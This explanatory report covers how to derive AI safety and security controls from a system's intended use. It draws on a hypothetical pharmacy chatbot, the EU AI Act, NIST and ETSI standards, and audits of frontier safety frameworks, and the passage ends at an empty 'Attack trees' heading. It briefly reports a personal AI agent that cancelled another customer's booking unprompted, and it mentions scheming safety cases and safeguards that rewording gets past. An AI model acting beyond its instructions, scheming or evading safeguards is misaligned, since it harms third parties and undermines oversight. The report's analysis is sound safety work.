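# Matching AI safety, security and robustness controls to the intended use

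## What a use case is and how controls follow from it

Matching AI controls to the intended use means starting from a system's stated job and working out what could go wrong in that job, which protections it needs, and what evidence would show that they are good enough. The approach comes from safety engineering, which began around 1950 with the risks of space flight and some military equipment. Developers apply it to narrow systems, such as an alert that warns nurses about a patient or the software that drives a car. They also try to apply it to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but it fits these less well because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with them.

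A use case is a stated task for an AI system, together with its users, the people it affects, the setting and the actions the system may take. The developer derives controls from the use case. A control is any measure that lowers a risk, whether in the model, the surrounding system or the organisation. The setting alone can change which controls make sense. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can apply and very dependable control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

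### Safety, security and robustness

Researchers use the terms safety, security and robustness loosely. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus even on which research topics belong to AI safety. In this report, safety means that a system causes no unacceptable harm, and security means that it resists attackers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes safety as protecting a system's surroundings from the system, and security as the reverse. Robustness means that a system keeps performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change, whether accidentally or deliberately.

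A system can be safe, secure or robust without being all three. A hospital's dosing calculator that keeps out every intruder is secure, but it is unsafe if its dosing table for children is wrong. A museum's chatbot is insecure if any visitor can get it to depart from its script, even if it never harms anyone. A fraud detector that stays accurate on every disguised transaction is robust, but it is insecure if its customer records are stored in a database with no access controls.

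A system can also be robust without being safe, or safe without being robust. Khlaaf compares two requirements for a self-driving car. It must move into the correct lane for its next turn, and it must never cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that finds its lane in rain, fog and darkness is robust at that task, but it is unsafe if it cuts off other drivers each time. Another car might pull over safely and stop at the first drop of rain, but it would not be robust. Khlaaf uses the two requirements to argue that a system can do what its makers intended and still do harm, which developers should keep in mind when they start from the intended use.

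Policy documents tend to group safety, security and robustness together. In its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government made "Safety, security and robustness" one of five principles, explaining that the concepts overlap too much to separate. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* covers "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and gives the example of connected cars, where a lapse in digital security can create a danger on the road. Grouping them is sensible for a principle, but developers still need to distinguish them because they can learn little from a month of ordinary use about how a system would hold up against a determined attacker.

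### From the use case to evidence, and back again

In a hypothetical example of the steps, an online pharmacy builds a chat assistant on a general-purpose language model that it rents from another company.

| Part of the use case | The pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about medicines, look up orders, issue refunds |
| Users | Adult customers, logged in to their own accounts, writing in English |
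| People affected | The customers, the children or parents they buy for, the pharmacists who take over difficult conversations |
| Operating conditions | Text chat on the pharmacy's website; medicines in the current catalogue; leaflets and order database available; a pharmacist on duty |
| Permitted actions | Explain the approved leaflets; read orders on the customer's own account; refund up to £50 per order to the original card; hand over to a pharmacist |
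| Excluded uses | Diagnosis, choosing a dose for a particular person, changing prescriptions, emergencies, advice about animals, access to other accounts |

The intended purpose, a legal term in the EU AI Act, is the use for which the provider supplies the system, as declared in its documents. Operating conditions are the range of inputs, places and circumstances in which the system is meant to work. Engineers in automated driving call them the operational design domain.

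The pharmacy uses this description to identify hazards and possible misuse. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in its setting, with or without an attacker. Examples include the assistant wrongly telling a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and someone being able to get a refund they aren't entitled to. For deliberate misuse, the team may also write a threat profile. It describes who might misuse the system, the chain of tasks they must complete, where the system helps them, and what harm results.

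Some controls, such as refusal training, input or output filters, and access limits, are safeguards against misuse. Others provide human oversight by letting a person, here the pharmacist, understand, check, correct or stop the system. Layering controls helps only if they fail independently. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, so a second copy of a language model is a weaker check on the first than a table of known drug interactions.

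The team can start from ready-made lists of controls. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how NIST, the US standards institute, tailors a common catalogue of security controls to a technology, a mission and an operating environment. But NIST's use cases are broad types of system, such as generative AI or a single AI agent that takes actions. The pharmacy's assistant and a travel agency's assistant would draw on much the same list, so the pharmacy would still have to identify the hazards of medicines itself.

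The team needs to identify the hazards and controls before it can sensibly choose what to train for and what to measure. The training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, is nearly always a measurable proxy for the outcome the developer wants. Customer ratings, for example, are a flawed proxy for good advice because customers can give five stars to a confident wrong answer. The team must also set an operating threshold, the score at which a system acts, alerts or blocks. If the assistant hands over to the pharmacist at the slightest doubt, the pharmacist gets too many trivial questions, but if it waits for strong doubt, more wrong answers reach customers.

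The next step is to gather evidence, partly through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. The developer compiles the results into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Many engineers call this a "safety case" when the argument concerns safety. The developer should also use the case to disclose the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

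Developers can leave the stated use and conditions vague. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. They could infer that the company's employees would use it, but found no full account of which teams would use it, for what purposes and under what oversight.

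After release, the pharmacy monitors the assistant, and the team returns to the use case whenever the use, the hazards, the controls or the model change. The supplier may replace the rented model overnight, in which case the pharmacy's test results are for a model it no longer uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates beyond the system owner's control among the reasons classical assurance breaks down for AI, along with abilities discovered only after deployment.

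### Three kinds of unwanted use

Things can go wrong with the assistant through honest error or over-reliance, use outside its purpose, or malice. These causes differ in how the user's wishes relate to the pharmacy's.

In cases of honest error, the customer and the pharmacy both want a correct answer. For example, a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets, and she believes its fluent but wrong answer. This is over-reliance, which means trusting an answer without doing the checking it needed. A filter for suspicious requests would not help, because the pharmacy invited this kind of question. The useful controls are answers tied to the leaflet, wording that makes any uncertainty clear, and a quick route to the pharmacist.

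Use outside the purpose involves no ill will either, but the customer wants something the pharmacy never set out to supply. He might describe a rash and ask what it is, or ask how much of his own painkiller to give the dog. Much of this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems makes predictable. Making the assistant more accurate about the leaflets will not help him, because they do not cover these questions. The assistant has to recognise that the question falls outside its job and send him to a doctor or a vet.

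Malicious misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, such as claiming refunds for parcels that did arrive or trying to read a stranger's prescriptions. People who do this will lie to the assistant, so a control that depends on how the assistant interprets the conversation is a poor last defence. The £50 limit and the account check belong in the order system, where nothing said in the chat can change them. Logs and account suspension deal with fraudsters who make repeated claims under the limit.

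A control designed to stop malicious acts can also prevent accidents. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a personal AI agent that was asked whether it could move its user up a gym-class waiting list. The agent cancelled another customer's place, though the user had never told it to. A check on who owned the booking would have stopped the agent, just as it would have stopped someone trying to cancel the place maliciously.

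### Why general-purpose models strain the scheme

Every step so far depends on the description in the table, but the company that trained the underlying model has no such table. Its model may be used in a pharmacy, a school and a law firm. Khlaaf argues that without a defined set of operating conditions, evaluating a general model's risk is intractable, because there are too many applications and each has its own risks. She proposes defining operating conditions for AI systems generally, as the car industry does for automated driving. These would help whoever builds the application, but they would help the model's original developer only to the extent that it is willing to name some uses and rule out others.

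Safety engineers faced a milder form of this problem before language models. Car standards let a supplier analyse a component apart from any particular vehicle, and McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is hard even for a flat electric motor. The motor might drive each wheel separately, the back axle, or the two rear wheels, and the analyst has to work through every arrangement. A motor has only a few arrangements, but there is no list of uses to work through for a language model.

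McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" for the safety work that model developers do on capabilities in general, and "downstream" for the assessment of a product in its setting. Downstream, engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. Upstream, in tests published as of early 2025, attackers got past models' safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues do not call the second figure unacceptable, since that depends on the use. The two figures are also difficult to compare, because the first is a failure rate in ordinary operation and the second is the rate at which deliberate attacks succeed.

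### Does safety belong to the model or to its use?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the claim in their title mainly by discussing misuse. Their central example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text is an ordinary message about, say, an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, and the model that writes the text has no access to that page. Because an adversary can always withhold such context, a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also stop honest marketing. They make a similar point about disinformation. A model that never produced a falsehood could still supply accurate summaries for someone else to frame misleadingly, and they cite research in which true but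 misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

They therefore conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) connects this view to older work in safety science, which treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system that is hard to express in terms of its components.

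Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They say sexual abuse material involving children is harmful however it is used, so training a model to refuse to generate it is clearly right. They first put non-consensual intimate images in the same class, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. They added that a blanket refusal to generate nudes is still worthwhile. So a model may be a good place for a control even when it lacks the decisive context, provided that refusing the whole category has little downside. That concession seems to narrow the thesis more than its title suggests.

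O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. A stronger reply is that some controls are available only to the first developer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft also known as NIST AI 800-1, explains why. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt.) Unlike the pharmacy, which rents its model, first developers know the most about the model's design and baseline abilities, can act early to reduce risk across many later applications, and decide how the model is first made available to others.

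The Institute accepts that misuse risk depends on more than the model. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it looks at marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. It also lists seven challenges in managing misuse, which are a fair test of both positions.

Four of the challenges support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. First, foundation models end up in domains and systems that their developers never considered. Second, the model is only one part of the risk, because serious harm often requires a chain of tasks and the model helps with only a few of them. Existing controls on physical materials may matter more. Third, test results may not carry over to real situations. A model can appear to have a dangerous ability on a simple benchmark but not in a more realistic test. Fourth, safeguards are often brittle, because models trained to decline harmful requests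 will often comply when the requests are reworded. This fourth judgement dates from January 2025 and is the most likely to change as engineering improves. The first two challenges would remain even if nobody could break a safeguard.

Two challenges support the opposite view. First, the amount of data or computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its capacity for misuse. This weakens the case for legal thresholds based on computing power, which Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise, but it means that somebody has to measure each model directly. Before release, only the original developer can do that or give others access. Second, some of those measurements need scarce expertise, which is closely guarded in the case of chemical and biological weapons. Model developers may lack it, and an online pharmacy is very unlikely to have it.

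The remaining challenge is that testers struggle to imitate a real attacker's time, resources and skill. This equally weakens a developer's claim that its model withstood attack and the outside red-teaming that Narayanan and Kapoor want as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, with few exceptions, nobody can call a model safe without naming a use. Their claim about where defences belong holds for misuse that looks like ordinary work, such as the false refund request, which no model developer could recognise without the pharmacy's records. It does not hold for measuring dangerous abilities before release or for guarding the model against theft. This division fits the UK government's white paper, which proposed that legal responsibility should go to whoever is best able to identify, assess and mitigate a risk. In 2023,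 however, the government thought it too soon to decide who that was along the supply chain.

Dividing the work this way requires the parties to share information. McDermid and colleagues suggest research on how to turn the general weaknesses found in upstream testing into specific questions downstream. For example, models can do worse when conditions differ from their training data, which raises the question of whether a self-driving car trained in France would misread road signs in Germany. In the pharmacy's case, the model's developer might report that the model tends to invent facts when its source text doesn't contain the answer. The pharmacy would then have to find out which of its leaflets don't answer the questions that customers ask.

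## What laws and standards ask, and what audits find developers doing

Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend largely on the purpose it states for its system. Most of the detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Others are standalone systems used for sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system in its work the deployer.

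### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use as well as the task. The definition draws on everything the provider supplies about the system, including sales material, instructions and technical documentation. Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks CVs. Its manual limits the tool to warehouse jobs, but its brochure offers it for any vacancy. The company cannot rely on the manual alone, because the brochure also helps define the intended purpose.

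With this tool, reasonably foreseeable misuse could come from people or from other software. A recruiter in a hurry might reject everyone below the top twenty without opening their CVs, although the manual says to read them all. Another program at the employer might use the scores to send rejections automatically. The Act's definition of such misuse does not depend on the user's motive, so it can probably cover some predictable malicious use, but the Act deals with attackers mainly in Article 15.

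A system's intended purpose comes from its provider's documents, so the provider can narrow it by forbidding a use. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant whose terms might forbid filtering job applications. An employee who used it to screen CVs anyway would change its intended purpose for that employer. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. A lawyer quoted in the article thinks these provisions could be a "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers without realising it.

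There is a good argument for putting responsibility on whoever chose the use, but the employer in this example cannot retrain the assistant and probably knows little about how the model was built. The duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not, by itself, require the assistant's supplier to plan for recruiters who ignore the ban.

### Managing risk under Article 9

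Providers of high-risk systems must manage risk throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after release.
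4. Adopt measures to address the risks.

The article is not entirely clear about whether the provider must address the risks of misuse. It requires the provider to evaluate those risks, but the clause on adopting measures refers only to the risks of intended use. A later paragraph more broadly requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated, as far as is technically feasible. A cautious provider would follow the broader wording.

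Article 9 also gives some controls priority over others. The provider should first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, then add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the CV tool, warning recruiters to read every application would not be enough if the provider could easily make the tool block a rejection until someone had opened the CV. The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

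After these measures, both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be acceptable. The overall requirement matters because forty small risks that are each tolerable alone may be unacceptable together. Article 9 doesn't give a figure for what is acceptable.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance to suit the intended purpose. The CV tool's provider might require that the tool place no more than 2% of well-qualified applicants in the bottom half of the ranking. Setting this limit before the test prevents the provider from getting 5% and then deciding that 5% is acceptable, but the provider could still choose a poor metric. For example, if the test measured how often the tool agreed with past recruiters, the tool would score well by repeating their mistakes.

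### Accuracy, attackers and human oversight

According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An employer that buys the CV tool should therefore be able to see how the provider measured accuracy in its tests and judge whether that measure suits the employer's own vacancies. The article also requires an appropriate level of robustness, including resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

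Its security requirements concern outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, providers must, where appropriate, guard against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The CV tool receives documents from strangers who have a strong interest in the result, so deliberately misleading inputs deserve particular attention. The provider of a tool that predicts when a factory's own machines will break down might worry more about tampering with the sensor data used in training.

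Article 14, on human oversight, aims to prevent or minimise risk in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it, and interrupt or stop the system. *Article 14* also requires the provider to enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

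A much more specific rule covers systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately verify the identification before anyone acts on it. The guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight* stresses that the checks must be separate, so a colleague who merely countersigns the first person's decision does not meet the requirement. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

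The duty on automation bias is harder to enforce. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. This seems right for the CV tool. Its provider can add a notice about over-reliance, but the employer decides how much time a recruiter has for each application. Experiments can test whether awareness of the bias improves people's decisions at all.

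### When the EU duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. National Law Review reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

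Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to choose suitable thresholds but doesn't specify how. Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply much of that detail, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Commission had proposed linking the delay to the readiness of this kind of support, but the final law has fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies can now plan around a known date, but they may have to comply before all the standards they want to use are finished.

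### How the United States handles changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer history of regulating products by their intended use. It bases a device's intended use on the objective intent of those legally responsible for its labelling, which it can infer from their claims, the device's design and how they distribute it. As in the EU, a manufacturer cannot determine the intended use through careful labelling alone. But an authorised device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because its manufacturer knows that doctors are using it for something else.

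Intended use also affects how a device reaches the market. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technological differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

AI complicates this because manufacturers may want to keep retraining a model after clearance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve or clear a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes before making them. FDA guidance recommends that the plan also cover the methods for developing and testing the changes, and their expected benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. If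 the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. The manufacturer could not use the same plan to turn the software into a tool for diagnosing tumours.

The EU Act's definition of a substantial modification also allows for planned changes. Under the European Commission's text, a modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also either affect the system's compliance or change its intended purpose. Both approaches work best when the company that planned the change also controls the model, so the online pharmacy, which rents its model, is in a weaker position.

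### ETSI's security standard

In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI adopted EN 304 223, a security standard for AI. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. It distinguishes between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who embed or maintain it in their own infrastructure. One company can be both. In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, which matters for several of the provisions that deal most directly with the use case.

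| Subject | What the provision covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Problem to be solved | Document the business need or problem, the security risks and the plans for reducing them, when deciding whether to create the system | Required |
| Superfluous functions | Manage the security risks of a model that does more than the system needs | Required |
| Permissions | Give the system only the access to other systems that its function requires, and assess the risk | Required |
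| Oversight used as a control | Design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through oversight | Required |
| Appropriate use | Give users guidance that includes limitations and possible failures | Required |
| Prohibited uses | Make users aware of them | Recommended |

The provision on superfluous functions is especially relevant to general-purpose models. ETSI's example is a model that can handle several types of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. The pharmacy's assistant only needs to read text, so the pharmacy could switch off image uploads and avoid any security problems they might bring. It can make that decision only because it has written down the assistant's job. The model's developer could not make the same decision for every customer, because some may need the model to read images.

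The rule on permissions supports the pharmacy's £50 refund limit, because the assistant can do its job without being able to issue unlimited refunds to any card.

ETSI only recommends building in the means for human oversight. But if a company relies on oversight to control a risk, it must verify the technical measures involved. The pharmacy would have to check that a difficult conversation reaches the pharmacist and that she can intervene in time. Those checks would not show whether she recognizes a wrong answer.

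ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about AI security threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. Developers and operators must themselves rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. Operators must also tell users before updating a model. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

The standard lets operators consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk when deciding what to apply, so two companies can follow the same provision and end up with very different levels of protection. It is also a security standard, so it would do little about a medicine leaflet that was simply out of date.

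### NIST's control overlays

In the United States, NIST calls each tailored version of its control catalogue an overlay. To make one, it can select controls, change their wording, add guidance, or fill in settings that the general catalogue leaves open. For example, a draft outline of the overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) applies the general principle of "least privilege" to the models and the data pipelines that feed them. Least privilege means giving people and programs no more access than they need.

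NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents working together, and the work of AI developers. An organisation could combine several overlays. Separate overlays make sense because the systems need different powers. A predictive model may only produce a score, but an agent can act in other software, so giving an agent too much access usually has worse consequences.

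The draft for predictive AI shows how NIST intends to proceed. NIST first matches known attacks on AI with controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, assuming the system needs NIST's "moderate" level of protection, and tailors the rest. It applies this method to two business tasks, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants.

The second task is much the same as the CV tool's, but the overlay addresses a narrower set of problems than the EU Act. NIST is mainly concerned with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Its proposed controls could help an employer stop someone from tampering with the model or stealing applicants' data. They would do less to detect whether a model that nobody had attacked consistently ranked qualified older applicants too low, so even an employer that applied the overlay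 perfectly would have to investigate that hazard separately.

The overlays are also far from finished. In January 2026, NIST planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of the US fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 but lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, which NIST describes as incomplete.

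That update renamed the project from *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* to *Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents. The new name could mislead newcomers, because the project still covers ordinary predictive systems, such as those that schedule machine maintenance.

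### What frontier developers promise

For the most capable general-purpose models, laws rely less on a stated use and more on the developer's own safety framework. This is the company's policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. Developers can show compliance with the EU Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks.

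In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". One or two researchers made the initial judgements, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

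The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
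| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on assurance processes, with a median of 6%. Stelling and colleagues use the term for measures against loss of control, especially ways of giving positive evidence, such as an assurance case, that a model is safe when security and misuse safeguards are not enough. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%. Most companies described research they hoped to do rather than a method they were ready to use, perhaps because the science is still unsettled.

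No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk it had not already listed. This is a serious gap for models whose uses nobody can list in advance. Only Meta and xAI stood out for publishing concrete scenarios of how someone might use a model to cause harm, which bring a framework closer to a threat profile.

No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on how often its misuse safeguards could fail. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed. Article 9 will require the provider of a CV-ranking tool to set measurable thresholds in advance. The comparison is not exact, because Article 9 does not require the provider to publish its thresholds, and the AI companies may have private ones. Even so, outsiders cannot tell from most of the companies' frameworks how well a safeguard must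 work before release.

The companies also made few commitments about what they would do after release. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or below on monitoring for new risks. ETSI's standard has a related weakness, because it requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour. NIST's report AI 800-4 covers monitoring more broadly, and identifies current practices and challenges from workshops with practitioners and a review of published research.

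The framework scores warrant caution. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, SaferAI staff helped develop it, and SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The study disclosed that involvement. Its results predate the new version of Anthropic's framework released in February 2026. A low percentage measures how much is missing from a document by this standard, not the probability that the company's models are unsafe.

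Developers' ranking depends heavily on which evidence the assessors consider. On their frameworks alone, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considered other evidence such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on some points and to Google DeepMind's more discretionary wording.

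### Looking inside an organisation

Interviews can reveal things that a published policy does not. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for outside assessors to evaluate individual AI systems. The assessor interviews people ranging from senior managers to the system's users, collects evidence such as data and test results, and rates the work at each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The ratings cover how the organisation made its decisions and what resulted.

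They tried it on a large private firm's tool for labelling business documents, which the firm had already abandoned, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people for the first and seven for the second. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions.

The interviews revealed problems at the first step, deciding what the system was for. Managers at the private firm had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. A designer described the outcome of one project as "building something that no one was asking for". Better security or a more accurate model would not have fixed that problem. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the tool would affect people but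 could not get any concrete information.

Kim and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. They did not examine the systems' data, models or test results, so they tested only part of their procedure. The study covered two systems and a small group of experts recruited through personal contacts and referrals, so it cannot establish that the procedure makes AI safer. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services. The study's best-supported finding is that early interviews can reveal basic mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

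One expert thought the procedure was less suited to general-purpose AI, which makes sense because the assessor starts by asking what problem the system solves, and the organisation needs a reasonably specific answer.

### What documents can show, and why companies disclose little

When a company puts its commitments in writing, others can check whether it has kept them, and can compare versions to see whether it has weakened them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the company removed from the final version. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its evaluations, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

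Reading a company's framework cannot show whether its safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method could overrate a company that promises to test its filters every month but uses tests that are far too easy. It could also underrate a company that runs excellent tests but publishes almost nothing about them.

Companies have reasons to avoid detailed promises, which can expose them to legal liability. A law that fines a company for breaking its own framework may further encourage vague commitments. Some companies also consider the evidence too weak to support firm promises. Cohere left out risks such as autonomous self-replication because it said research on their likelihood lacked mature methods and clear explanations of how the harm would occur. Flexible language may also be practical when a company does not yet know which safeguards will work.

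Stelling and colleagues object that this flexibility prevents outsiders from predicting what a company will do or checking later whether it kept its word. They respond to the concern about liability by arguing that exposure to it is part of the accountability these frameworks are meant to provide. Their objection is strongest for decisions that companies could specify now, such as who can stop a release, and weaker for exact technical limits on risks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

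As a compromise, independent auditors could check sensitive details privately. Stelling and colleagues say this can provide accountability even without firm public commitments. Of the companies, only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification of their misuse safeguards, and both left it to their own discretion.

Companies may resist third-party assurance for practical reasons. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, since internal teams usually know the business and the system better. Others mentioned the time and money involved. Internal teams do know more, but they also answer to the managers who want the product released. An outside assessor with enough access to the system could test their claims, but one who receives only the framework could check little more than the public can.

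## Methods for working out hazards and misuse from a use case

Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks, but doesn't specify a method. Security engineers usually start with an attacker and work out what they could do, while safety engineers usually start with a harm and work backwards to the conditions that could produce it. The pharmacy needs both approaches because its assistant's users will include fraudsters as well as honest customers who believe a wrong answer.

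### Misuse cases

Software designers often describe a planned system as a set of use cases, in the narrower sense of things a user does with it, such as ordering goods. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl add the misuse case, a function that the system should not allow, and the "mis-actor", someone who would initiate it.

The team starts with what ordinary users want and sets security aside, because the possible misuses depend on what the system can do. It then adds the likely attackers, described as precisely as possible. "A competitor who wants to sabotage the shop" is more useful than "a criminal" because it includes a motive. Next, the team looks for misuses that rely on the system's normal functions. For example, the pharmacy's assistant can issue refunds and read orders, so someone could claim a refund for a parcel that arrived or try to see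 a stranger's order.

Each misuse case records the steps, the worst outcome, whom it would harm and the conditions it depends on. The conditions are particularly useful because removing one can block the misuse. Sindre and Opdahl give the example of an online shop whose operator has special privileges and can log on over the network, so a thief who obtains the operator's password gains the same privileges. If the shop accepted that password only from a machine in its own office, a thief elsewhere could do much less with it.

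Sindre and Opdahl advise teams to state what must not happen before they decide how to prevent it. "Nobody can get a refund for a parcel that arrived" is a requirement, and asking the courier for proof of delivery is one way to meet it. The analysis can also show that a function takes more work than it seems to. Suppose a manager wants the pharmacy's assistant to change delivery addresses. The feature might take a day to build, but anyone with a stolen password could use it to divert a stranger's medicines. Preventing that might take months, so the pharmacy might sensibly leave the feature out.

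The article *Misuse Cases* compares the process to chess, in which a player anticipates the opponent's best move and blocks it. The method depends on the team's imagination, because a team can guard only against misuse it has thought of. Sindre and Opdahl at first tried the method only on small examples. Their 2008 paper, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*, reviewed the later work, including empirical evaluations.

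### Attack trees

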